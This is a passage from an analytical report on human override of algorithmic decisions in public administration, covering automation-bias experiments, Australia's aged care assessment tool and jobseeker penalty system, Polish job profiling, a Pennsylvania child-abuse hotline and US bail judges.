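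A good prediction can also change how cautious people are. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 lay participants, about half of whom considered bail cases and half government loans for home improvement. They randomly assigned participants to either estimate risk or make the decision, with or without a risk score. This let them distinguish how risky people thought a case was from how much risk they would accept.

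In the loan cases, seeing the score lowered people's average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have sharply reduced rejections. The rejection rate stayed about the same (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, p = 0.16) because the score also made people more cautious. When they judged an applicant's risk of default to be 30%, they had a 9% chance of rejecting the applicant without the score and a 19% chance with it. Green and Chen estimate that this extra caution raised the rejection rate by 8.3 percentage points. In the bail cases, the equivalent change widened the gap between black and white detention rates by an estimated 1.9 percentage points.

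An override table would not show any of this, because the score did not recommend a decision that anyone could override. How much risk a loan programme should accept is a question for legislators, but here seeing the score changed the answer. Participants did not seem to notice the change. The main doubt is whether loan officers and judges would react like people recruited online.

### What helps people catch errors

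Some participants in the 2019 experiment had to record their own estimate before they saw the score, and could then revise it. This gave the best results, but the improvement over simply showing the score was tiny, from 0.774 to 0.782 for bail (p = 0.041) and from 0.802 to 0.813 for loans (p = 0.019). It had a much larger effect on racial disparity, reducing the gap between the score's influence on estimates for black defendants and for white defendants by 81.5%. This is probably the best reason to use the method, although officials who decide every case twice will get through fewer cases.

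In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants made a guess, then saw a language model's guess and moved towards it, though less strongly when it was wrong. Participants who also saw arguments were more accurate on cases the model got wrong (p < 0.001), but this result was exploratory and the study found no overall gain in accuracy.

Many policies require a system to explain its outputs. In the 2019 experiment, Green and Chen told some participants which facts had raised or lowered the score, but this did not make them more accurate. Selten and colleagues found that explanations did not increase police officers' trust in recommendations. One likely reason is that an explanation lists the information the system used, while the official needs to know what information was missing or wrong. For the program that refused Ana, a more useful screen would show "employment ended 30 June, from the tax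 authority" beside her dismissal letter. Gosciak and colleagues similarly propose that chatbots quote the policy text so that caseworkers can check it, and they are testing whether this improves accuracy.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest testing confidence scores and general warnings but are not very hopeful about either. They cite research in which confidence scores did not improve accuracy when people and models made similar mistakes. There is limited evidence that general warnings work, and they may also make people distrust good advice. A confidence score would not help in Ana's case, because a program that compares two dates would give the same score whether the dates were right or wrong.

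Training people by telling them how each case turned out backfired in the 2019 experiment. Participants who learned after each estimate whether the defendant had broken the terms of release scored 0.751, almost the same as people who never saw a risk score. Every outcome was a yes or a no, so many participants began to predict 0% or 100%. Training on errors that an official can verify in the file, such as a wrong date, avoids this problem.

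A study of military cadets provides more hopeful but weaker evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify a military target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task. This may be due to their training, which includes courses on using AI, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

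Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people follow more bad advice from a consistently accurate system than from one whose accuracy varies. So as a benefits system improves, its staff may get worse at noticing the remaining errors. Regular practice on files with known errors might prevent this, and an agency could easily test that.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked data labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. This is a problem for the earlier proposal that officials record the fact justifying each override. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a page of typing, a tired caseworker will agree. The agency should therefore keep written reasons short, and could also ask for a line of explanation in a random sample of the cases where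 staff agreed.

There is less evidence about time pressure. The caseworkers in Los Angeles set their own pace and took about 38 seconds per question, with or without the chatbot. They might have checked less under a quota, but the experiment did not include one.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child welfare screening, cites earlier research showing that people have less automation bias when they expect to answer to others for their decisions. It probably also matters which decisions they must answer for. A caseworker who must defend her overrides but never her agreements can protect herself by agreeing with the system every time. It would be better to hold her responsible for the accuracy of a random sample of her decisions, if she has the time and information to get them right.

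### Experiments and real offices

Officials at work often give a system's output less weight than these experiments suggest. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on real decisions about bail and sentencing.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) found a similar pattern in child protection. Their paper, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied teams in a large US county who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A fault in the county's software let a predictive risk score appear in the teams' morning meetings but not in the afternoon ones. The paper used this accident to compare about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Teams with access to the score took up fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the remaining cases to a less intrusive track. The effects were small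 and faded with time, and the score did not change decisions on higher-risk reports.

The score was based on family history and did not include the facts of the new report. A team that departed from it may have been careless or may have read the report properly, and the comparison does not show which. Haim and Vaithianathan also describe a randomised field trial in a similar setting, by Grimon and Mills (2025), that measured what happened to the children. Giving staff access to a predictive tool reduced injuries reported by hospitals and narrowed racial and economic gaps in intervention. A tool can therefore improve outcomes even if staff do not follow it closely.

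In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. Researchers could miss this in an experiment that makes every participant look at every score.

Most experiments also leave out the pressures that would make an official stop checking. In the Los Angeles study, no manager tracked how many cases participants finished, and their wrong answers did not affect any family's food assistance. Even so, almost 37% of the caseworkers failed a question that tested whether they were reading carefully. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of the real chatbot that inspired the study. Caseworkers in the pilot tended to use the chatbot less over time. If staff stop opening it, the benefit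 will be smaller than in an experiment where participants see every suggestion.

Researchers have begun to study the role of managers. In *Value alignment in the public sector* (2026), a trial registered in June, participants read about a randomly assigned management style and then say how a frontline official should act. They only read about a manager, though, which is much easier than working for a demanding one.

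An agency could get closer to real conditions by planting errors in some closed cases and mixing them, along with unaltered closed cases, into its staff's ordinary queue under the usual targets. Staff would know that such tests take place but not which files are tests, and the software would block any letter from a test file before it reached a claimant. The agency could then fill in the whole override table for its own office and see how the numbers change when it shortens the queue or allows five more minutes per case.

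## Override in systems that are in use

An agency can measure how well its staff override wrong outputs only if it lets them do so. Australia has withdrawn that power from the people who assess older Australians for care at home, and the dispute since then shows in unusual detail what an agency has to offer in its place. Earlier records from Polish job centres, a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania and American bail courts show what officials do when they can override outputs.

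### How the Integrated Assessment Tool sets funding

Support at Home is Australia's subsidised care programme for older people who live at home. A trained assessor visits or phones each applicant and records their health, mobility and circumstances, using one or more of 11 standard clinical tests. The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) then uses one algorithm to place the applicant at one of eight funding levels and another to set their priority for receiving the money. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm. Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told parliament that the system contains no artificial intelligence.

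The assessors work for contracted organisations. ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, a note by the national audit office, puts the contracts that the health department awarded in December 2024 at $1.5 billion over five years. After the assessment, a colleague called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision. The Aged Care Act 2024 requires delegates to set the funding level by the method in the government's rules, and in practice that method is the algorithm. A delegate who thinks the level is too low cannot lawfully choose a higher one.

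### How assessors lost the override

The department tested the IAT's questions in a three-month pilot that began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. It then asked the consultants Taylor Fry whether the data were good enough to build a classification on. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released their review under freedom of information law. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run a classification of this kind for a period without affecting anyone's funding. They did not examine whether the algorithm would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker, and said the option of keeping one was an important consideration in their review.

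This was good advice, because in such a trial the software gives every applicant a level while a person makes the real decision. The department can then count the disagreements, send a sample to clinicians who see neither answer, and find out whether the software or the person was usually closer to the clinicians' judgment. The pilot could not do this because its purpose was to collect data for building the classification. The data also had gaps. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. Very few took the cognitive tests in the first half of the pilot, before the department reminded assessors that the tests were important.

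The department says that more than 200,000 further assessments in 2024–25 led to changes in the classification algorithm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was not satisfied, pointing out that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports evidence to a Senate committee that nobody trialled the algorithm before the rollout. These accounts are compatible if the department trialled the questions at length but never trialled the final formula.

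The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence given at a Senate hearing that the decision to remove the override came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which the government delivered in May 2024. Yet departmental guidance from May 2025 still allowed assessors to adjust the tool's results. If both dates are right, the department promised assessors this power about a year after the government had decided to remove it.

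Just before the launch, assessors learned that they could no longer use the override function to change anyone's ongoing home support level, for example from 3 to 4. The department gave this instruction in a notice about its new manual for 1 November 2025. The function stayed in the software for other purposes, such as recommending residential care or a short-term programme for people near the end of life. Talking points for the department's managers described the new text as a clarification, but it banned overrides of home support levels. According to Liao, the department had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates before imposing the ban.

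### What the review figures measure

Without an override, an applicant who disagreed with her level had to ask for a review. Liao reports 989 requests between the launch and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. That is about ten times as many per month. Many more people were evidently unhappy with their results, although publicity about the tool and a change in the number of assessments could account for part of the rise.

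The department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request without legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

The four published categories add up to only 541, leaving 65 cases unaccounted for. Reviewers changed the decision in 59% of the 224 cases where they are known to have either changed or affirmed it. That share would be 46% if they affirmed all 65 missing cases and 68% if they changed them all. The 215 withdrawals could matter even more. Some of those people may have given up, and others may have got a better result from a new assessment and no longer needed the review.

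The 59% depends on who asks for review, so it is not the tool's error rate, and both a fairly accurate tool and a very inaccurate one could produce it. Suppose the tool assesses 10,000 people and places 300 of them (3%) too low. Forty of the 300 go to review, as do 28 of the other 9,700, and reviewers decide every case correctly. They change 40 of 68 decisions, which is 59%. If the tool instead placed 3,000 people (30%) too low, but still only 40 of them went to review, along with 28 of the other 7,000, reviewers would again change 59%.

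Very few people request a review. Rae expects about half a million assessments this year, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). At that pace, about 290,000 would take place in seven months, and roughly one in 300 would lead to a request. People who got more funding than they needed have no reason to ask for a review. Reviewers may also change a decision because the applicant's health has got worse or the assessor entered a wrong answer, neither of which is a fault in the algorithm.

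Nobody has published a better estimate. The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or measure how often people received wrong ones.

### Consistency and clinical judgement

The department argues that a fixed result is fairer to applicants. If assessors can raise a level whenever they think it right, a generous assessor's clients get more than equally frail people elsewhere. Assessors meet the applicant but not the people further down the queue, so most overrides would probably raise the level. Because the aged care budget is fixed, somebody else would then wait longer. Critics of the tool tend to pass over this problem, but anyone designing an override would need to address it.

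The department also argues that clinical judgement already enters the decision, because assessors use it when they choose the tests and record the answers. Rae similarly says there has "always been human oversight". But if judgement affects the answers, two assessors can record different answers for the same applicant. One may record that a woman walks safely on her own, while another notices her holding on to the furniture. The algorithm produces the same result from the same answers, but it cannot ensure that assessors record the same answers. The ban therefore produces less consistency than it might seem to, and the department could find out how much less by having two assessors visit the same sample of applicants.

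Rae adds that the new system is faster, with a median wait for an assessment of under a month, whereas people waited as long as ten months under the old one. The audit office gives an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the change, when about 113,150 people were waiting. That average left out some hospital assessments, and averages and medians are different measures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even a large improvement would be a weak argument for the ban, because most of the wait is for the assessment to happen, and an override at the end would lengthen only the cases in which somebody used it.

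Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* objects that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. The objection has some merit. If each test were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, a person who took all 11 would have a 43% chance of at least one wrong score ($1 - 0.95^{11}$). The chance of being assigned the wrong funding level would be lower, because few people take all 11 tests, a small error may not move a person across the boundary between two levels, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

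Open Forum's stronger point is that no studies compare the assessments with the services people went on to need. Without such a study, neither the department nor its critics can show whether the tool is accurate. The critics also suspect that the algorithm gives people systematically less than experts would. A trial without funding consequences could have settled that before launch.

The clearest evidence of a fault concerns people with motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to move, speak and breathe within a few years. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly rated these cases as less urgent than they were. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. An assessor who knows the disease would expect a patient who can still walk in March to need much more help by June, but questions about her condition in March may not capture this, however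 carefully the assessor answers them.

### Three ways to change a result

Joan, an invented 84-year-old applicant, gets level 3, but her assessor thinks she needs level 5. The available remedies would help her in different circumstances.

Suppose first that the assessor recorded by mistake that Joan can shower without help. The June version of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) includes new guidance for delegates on returning an assessment to the assessor for amendment. The assessor fixes the answer, the software recalculates and Joan may move up. This corrects the record without overriding the algorithm. It is quick, takes little work and is enough for ordinary mistakes.

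Now suppose that all the answers are right, but Joan has a rare illness that the questions do not capture. Editing the answers can't help her unless the assessor enters something false. Some assessors will understandably be tempted to distort the record, as the doctors in US veterans' hospitals did. But false answers would corrupt the data that the department uses to improve the algorithm and hide the faults that most need fixing.

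From 11 January 2027, Joan's assessor will be able to escalate the case instead, by advising that the IAT is unsuitable for Joan. If a delegate in the department agrees, Joan will get what Rae calls "an alternate clinically informed approach". This allows a result other than the algorithm's, but it moves the decision from the assessor, who has met Joan, to a delegate who has not. It also covers only complex conditions that the tool cannot properly assess. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which supports people in the aged care system, welcomed the change but wants to know how a person could appeal.

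In a third version, Joan has arthritis and mild memory loss, which the tool is designed to assess, but the formula gives too little weight to the two together. Her condition is probably too ordinary for escalation, so only an override would help. The Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 would provide one. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, introduced it, and the Senate passed it with votes from her party, the Greens and the independent David Pocock. The bill would let qualified assessors change the tool's output if they judged it clinically wrong. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a reassessment if they believed the algorithm had got their case wrong, and decision letters would have to explain how the assessor used the tool.

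The Ombudsman recommended a middle option between escalation and the bill, in which assessment delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The person who met Joan would then have to convince a colleague rather than an official in Canberra.

| Remedy | Who changes the result | When it applies | Position in December 2026 |
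|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the inputs | The assessor changes an answer and the algorithm recalculates | An answer is wrong or incomplete | Available |
| Escalation | A delegate in the department, on the assessor's advice | The tool cannot properly assess a complex condition | Starts on 11 January 2027 |
| Ombudsman's proposal | The assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | The department has "noted" it |
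| Senate bill | A qualified assessor | Clinical judgement shows the result to be wrong | The government can block it in the lower house |

Rae is right that escalation and override are "importantly different". The best argument for escalation is that a small group of officials in one place will apply the same standard to everyone, which protects the consistency the department values. Its weakness is that it depends on how many cases those officials take and how fast they decide them. If assessors escalated 1% of half a million assessments a year, the department would get about 100 cases a week. A month's delay may be tolerable for someone with arthritis but would be a serious loss for someone with motor neurone disease.

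The Ombudsman's proposal looks like the best of the four because it puts the decision close to the evidence and still requires a second person to agree. The department could deal with the cost by letting delegates move a person one level on their own authority and sending larger changes to Canberra.

### Where the Australian dispute stands

The Ombudsman published the report on 26 October 2026, six months after announcing the investigation. It found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with the Robodebt inquiry's two recommendations on automated decisions. According to the Weekly Times, it also found that the department had introduced the tool without meaningful risk assessment. The government accepted six of the ten recommendations. Rae said that the department had accepted the others "at least in principle", but the recommendation on override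 was only noted, which does not commit the department to acting on it.

The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October, so outsiders can now see a little more of it. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not sure that experts could use the material to reproduce a result. The government has also announced an independent review of the funding levels and priority categories, due to report in the first half of 2027.

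The human rights and age discrimination commissioners called human oversight essential in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). On 26 November, Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee wanted clinicians to be able to override the assessment algorithms. The subject matches an inquiry by the Senate Community Affairs References Committee, whose page *Support at Home Program* gave 24 November as the reporting date. The recommendation does not bind the government. As of early December 2026, assessors still cannot change a home support level. The next change they can count on is the escalation route in January.

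### Polish job centres

Restoring the power to override would not guarantee that anyone used it. From 2014, job centres in Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kind of help they could get. People in the third profile, whom the program rated as furthest from finding work, had the fewest options. Staff could change a profile they thought was wrong, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group.

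A rate this low would be harmless only if the program was almost always right, because staff cannot correct more errors than the number of profiles they change. If staff override a share $o$ of outputs and a share $e$ of outputs are wrong, they correct at most $o/e$ of the errors. If 5% of the profiles had been wrong, staff could have corrected no more than 12% of the errors, even if every change was correct.

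Niklas later gave three reasons why staff so rarely disagreed with the program. They lacked time to consider each case, they feared repercussions from supervisors, and they believed the program was objective. Only the last is automation bias. Better training might have reduced it, but staff who were short of time and afraid of repercussions would probably still have accepted the profile.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government needed a statute, not just a ministerial regulation, to set out which data it collected for profiling. The government abandoned profiling the following year, for reasons that had little to do with overrides.

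### A child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania

Staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, did much better. Since 2016, the county's hotline workers have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. A machine-learning model calculates the score from county records. For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the model, so some scores were too high or too low, and the workers didn't know about the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been and compared the workers' decisions on correct and incorrect scores.

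The workers responded to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. This is rare evidence from real cases that frontline officials can notice a system's mistakes without a warning, though it does not show that they noticed most of them.

The likely explanation is that the workers had other evidence. They had heard or read the caller's allegations, which the model did not use, and they could look up the family's history themselves. A wrong score would often have conflicted with this evidence. Joan's assessor also has other evidence after an hour in her home. Giving an override button to a clerk who sees only the score would achieve little.

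Overrides in the county also changed who came under investigation. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compared four years of decisions with those the algorithm alone would have made. The gap between the shares of black and white children whose cases staff sent for investigation was 9%, against 20% for the algorithm alone. The effect on accuracy was less clear. Workers told the researchers that they considered the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

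These records are several years old and come from a county that had put unusual effort into its tool. Even there, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami et al., 2022) found that pressures and incentives within the agency affected how much workers relied on the score. More recent research, including the study of morning meetings described earlier, finds that child welfare staff still often depart from scores.

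### Judges who override

American judges have the legal power, professional standing and job security that Polish clerks lacked. In many courts, a risk algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial, and the judge is free to disagree. It is hard to measure whether judges are right to disagree, because courts learn whether defendants return for trial only if the judge releases them, and some of those the judge detains are people the algorithm would have released.

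*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gets around this problem by using the fact that courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The behaviour of people released by lenient judges therefore helps to show how people detained by strict judges would have behaved. On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

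This is the strongest evidence against a broad power to override, because these were experienced professionals deciding real cases. But the study judged decisions by whether defendants broke the terms of their release, and a judge may have other legitimate reasons to let someone go home, such as a sick child who needs care. The result also depends on the court. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Showing the judge a risk assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of cash bail decisions, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse.

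*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail when a moderate-risk defendant was black than when he was white. Overrides widened a racial gap there but narrowed one in Allegheny County, so an agency needs to check its own figures for this effect.

The good judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study appeared to rely more on relevant information that the algorithm did not have, and to overreact less to striking events. This fits the earlier proposal that an official should have to identify a fact that the system lacks or has wrong. It also suggests that aged care assessors might do better than most bail judges, because an assessor mainly judges what a person can and cannot do now, much of which she can see, whereas a judge has to predict behaviour months ahead after a short hearing. But nobody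 has tested this for the IAT, and a department that introduces an override should test it before assuming that the assessors are right.

### What makes an override usable

An official corrects a wrong output only if several conditions are met. Suppose that assessors notice 80% of the wrong results, have time to act on 80% of those, believe that the guidance allows an override in 80% of the remaining cases, and are willing to risk a supervisor's displeasure in 80% of the rest. They then correct $0.8^4$, or 41%, of the errors. If training enabled them to notice every error, they would still correct only 51%. If the law forbids overrides, they correct none, whatever else the agency does.

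An override therefore needs a legal basis first. In Australia, changing the software or its manual would not have helped Joan, because the Aged Care Act ties her funding level to the prescribed method. Parliament would have to change the Act, or ministers the rules. The software then needs a working function that saves the new result and sends it to the payment system. The IAT seems close to this already, since assessors use an override function for other recommendations.

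Guidance can cancel both, because many frontline officials will never read the Act and learn what they may do from a manual or an email. The manual should give examples of good overrides as well as forbidden ones. It should also stay the same long enough for people to trust it. Australian assessors had little reason to trust their guidance, since they were promised an override in May and told in October not to use it.

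Overrides would take less staff time than agencies may fear. If assessors spent ten extra minutes on 5% of half a million assessments, that would add about 4,200 hours a year, the work of fewer than three full-time staff for the whole country. Noticing the errors takes more time, because someone has to look carefully at every result. With the IAT, the assessor already spends that time with the applicant. For a system like the one that refused Ana, the agency would have to pay staff for most of it.

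Officials also need to see the evidence behind the output. Allegheny's workers had the allegations and the family's records. To tell a wrong answer from a bad formula, an assessor needs to know which answers put Joan at level 3 and how close she was to level 4. The information the department published in October may be a start, but it would be more useful on the assessor's screen, next to the result.

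Protection from sanction is harder to arrange. A department can promise not to punish overrides and still discourage them by printing each team's override rate in a monthly report. The problem is worse with contractors, because an assessment organisation that hopes to renew its share of a $1.5 billion contract may not want to be known for disagreeing with the client's software. The contracts could prohibit minimum and maximum targets for overrides and require that assessors be judged on a random sample of their decisions.

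Written reasons would help to address the problem shown by the bail evidence. If assessors record the fact that justified each override, the agency can check later which kinds of reason lead to better decisions. It might find that "condition worsening quickly" is usually a good reason to override and that "family very distressed" is not. It could then allow overrides only for the reasons that work, or require a second signature on overrides by assessors who do worse than the algorithm. Removing the power from everyone would also take it from the assessors who, like the best 10% of judges, use it well.

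Someone who can change the system also has to see the reasons. Suppose delegates override 2% of all results, but 12% of those for people with motor neurone disease (36 of 300). At the usual rate, they would override about six of the 300, and chance would rarely produce more than a dozen. A monthly count by diagnosis would make the fault obvious. In the real case, assessors could not create this kind of record, and a separate pathway was announced seven months after the launch.

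The accountable official should receive this count directly and be required to reply within a fixed time, either by changing the formula or by publishing a reason for keeping it. If she changes it, the department should rerun all assessments since the launch for people with the same condition, which is easy when the answers are still on file. While she decides, overrides protect only the people whose assessors use them.

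## A documented pause: Australia's jobseeker penalty system

Australia's aged care assessors have software that can record an override, but the law doesn't let them use it on funding levels. Officials who penalise jobseekers had the opposite problem, because from April 2022 the law allowed them to let a person keep a payment but the software cancelled it anyway. The department in charge took almost ten months after the first warning to stop these cancellations, and some of the penalties it paused are still off in December 2026. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reconstructs what happened, decision by decision.

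### From demerit to cancellation

The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) is the penalty system for people who must look for work, attend appointments or complete other tasks in return for income support. It began in July 2018 and runs on a large, mostly automated computer system. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides the heaviest penalties. Contracted employment agencies, known as providers, set most people's tasks and record when someone misses one.

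Jobseekers can get a demerit from their provider each time they miss a task without a valid reason. After three demerits, the provider interviews them to check whether the tasks suit them. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment, and if it finds them capable of the tasks, they enter the government's "Penalty Zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs them one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they go four weeks without money and have to reapply. Even at the lowest rate the Ombudsman quotes for 2025, $715.10 a fortnight, they would lose about $1,430 over those four weeks.

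### The change from "must" to "may"

Suppose Daniel's third failure is sleeping through a morning appointment, and he turns up that afternoon. An official decides that oversleeping is no excuse. Under the original wording of section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act, the government "must" then reduce or cancel his payment. Parliament changed this to "may" from 8 April 2022, and the government's notes to the bill gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment and attends later that day. Officials then had to decide whether a jobseeker had an excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was appropriate.

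When a Services Australia official recorded that a jobseeker had failed a task without an excuse, the computer system automatically cancelled the payment, as it had before the amendment. An official took part in every case, so DEWR could have described the process as having human oversight. Under section 6A the cancellations counted as the secretary's decisions, although no one had exercised the discretion over cancellation that the law now required.

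Between the amendment and the pause, this happened 985 times to 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the main employment service over most of the same period. Some of that gap may arise earlier, when providers issue demerits, so the gap does not measure the effect of the missing discretion.

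DEWR staff later reviewed the cancellations to find people who would have kept their payments if an official had applied the new law properly. By December 2025 they had recommended compensation in 651 cases, about two thirds of the total. The discretion would apparently have prevented most of the cancellations, though DEWR was judging its own mistakes, in some cases more than three years later.

### Why the checks missed it

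The mistake began in 2021, while DEWR was preparing the amendment. DEWR wanted the law to support what staff already did and expected no change to their procedures. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant.

Services Australia nearly caught the problem. In April 2021 its staff asked what removing the word "must" would mean and told DEWR that it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later. DEWR then repeated in an email that the process would stay the same, and said it understood that Services Australia had identified no impacts. Services Australia could not give the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached that conclusion. The government introduced the bill a month later.

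Both agencies had quality checks. DEWR tested each software release against its business rules, the written instructions that programmers turn into code. Nobody had changed those rules after the amendment, so software that cancelled every payment would pass. Services Australia checked whether law and policy supported officials' decisions, but its checkers also believed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

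The checks did find other faults. Between 2020 and 2024 DEWR identified five programming errors in the TCF. The first two kept people in the Penalty Zone too long and affected 1,165 jobseekers. The repairs then caused a third, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. The unlawful cancellations were harder to find than these errors because the software was working as DEWR intended, and DEWR had misunderstood the law.

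A test written from the statute could have exposed this in an afternoon. A tester would invent a jobseeker with no excuse, decide not to cancel the payment, and try to enter that decision, which the system apparently did not allow. Agencies could run such a test whenever Parliament amends a clause that their software applies. A lawyer who has not seen the business rules should write the test, since anyone who has seen them may repeat any errors in them.

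### Ten months from warning to pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate issue noticed that the cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice on this and received a draft in March 2024. The secretary acted on the draft by pausing the cancellations on 4 July, more than three months after DEWR received it. The final advice arrived in September.

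The Ombudsman accepted that some events had slowed DEWR down, and was unsure whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023, when the department knew only that there was a risk. By March 2024, DEWR knew enough to pause. The Ombudsman concluded that DEWR had apparently left jobseekers to bear the risk of unlawful cancellations instead of bearing it itself.

That criticism seems fair because DEWR had much less to lose than the jobseekers did. The cancellations affected 964 people over about 27 months, or about 36 a month. If DEWR had paused and the lawyers had turned out to be wrong, it would have paid about 36 people a month for four weeks each, around $51,000 a month at the lowest 2025 rate. Jobseekers would also have had less reason to attend appointments, but the overall loss would still have been small for a national department. Under the earlier pause calculation, a loss this small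 justifies stopping well before anyone is certain.

If the cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, about 360 people lost their payments in the ten months between the warning and the pause, including 110 to 150 after the draft advice arrived. By the standard of DEWR's review, about two thirds of the 360, or 240 people, would have kept their money if an official had exercised the discretion. These are rough estimates, because penalties may have become more or less common over the period.

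DEWR did not announce the pause. It first briefed the Ombudsman's staff on 27 November 2024, almost five months later, and the next day added a note to its quarterly statistics. In the note, DEWR wrote that cancellations appeared to have gone wrong in July 2024 and that it had "immediately stopped" them. It did not mention that it had known of the risk for 14 months. The secretary explained the problem to a Senate committee in February 2025, and DEWR began contacting the people affected on 5 June, eleven months after the pause.

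Because the pause was kept quiet, 964 people did not learn that they might have a claim while they could still have found their bank statements and remembered what they had told their providers. The argument for keeping such a pause quiet is that a penalty no longer deters people once they know it is off.

### One clause at a time

The July 2024 pause covered only one paragraph of one section of the legislation. The 2022 amendment had also given officials discretion over the smaller penalties of one or two weeks' lost payment, but DEWR did not pause those until March 2025.

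The system also kept cancelling payments under section 42AM, which applies to people whose payments are already suspended and who do not meet a "reconnection requirement" (a condition for ending the suspension) within four weeks. After the July pause, it automatically cancelled payments under this section for another 45 people who should have kept them. DEWR paused cancellations under section 42AM on 24 September 2024.

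These 45 can be only a small part of the cancellations under section 42AM. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, a joint statement by five welfare, legal and disability groups, puts the total at more than 80,000 in one year before the pause. At that rate, about 18,000 would have fallen in the 82 days between the July and September pauses. Many of those people had probably found work and no longer wanted the payment, so the total is a poor measure of mistakes. But it shows that DEWR began with one of the less common penalties.

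In *Secretary's statement 21 March 2025*, Natalie James, then head of DEWR, announced more pauses while lawyers and technical reviewers examined the system. DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* mentions another pause from 5 July 2025. That one probably applied to work refusal, since DEWR's other pauses have earlier dates.

| Penalty | Section | Paused | Position in December 2026 |
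|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for repeated failures | 42AF(2)(d) | 4 July 2024 | Expected back in early 2027 |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 42AM | 24 September 2024 | Restarted on 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation and a waiting period after losing a job through one's own conduct | 42AH | 5 March 2025 | Expected back in early 2027 |
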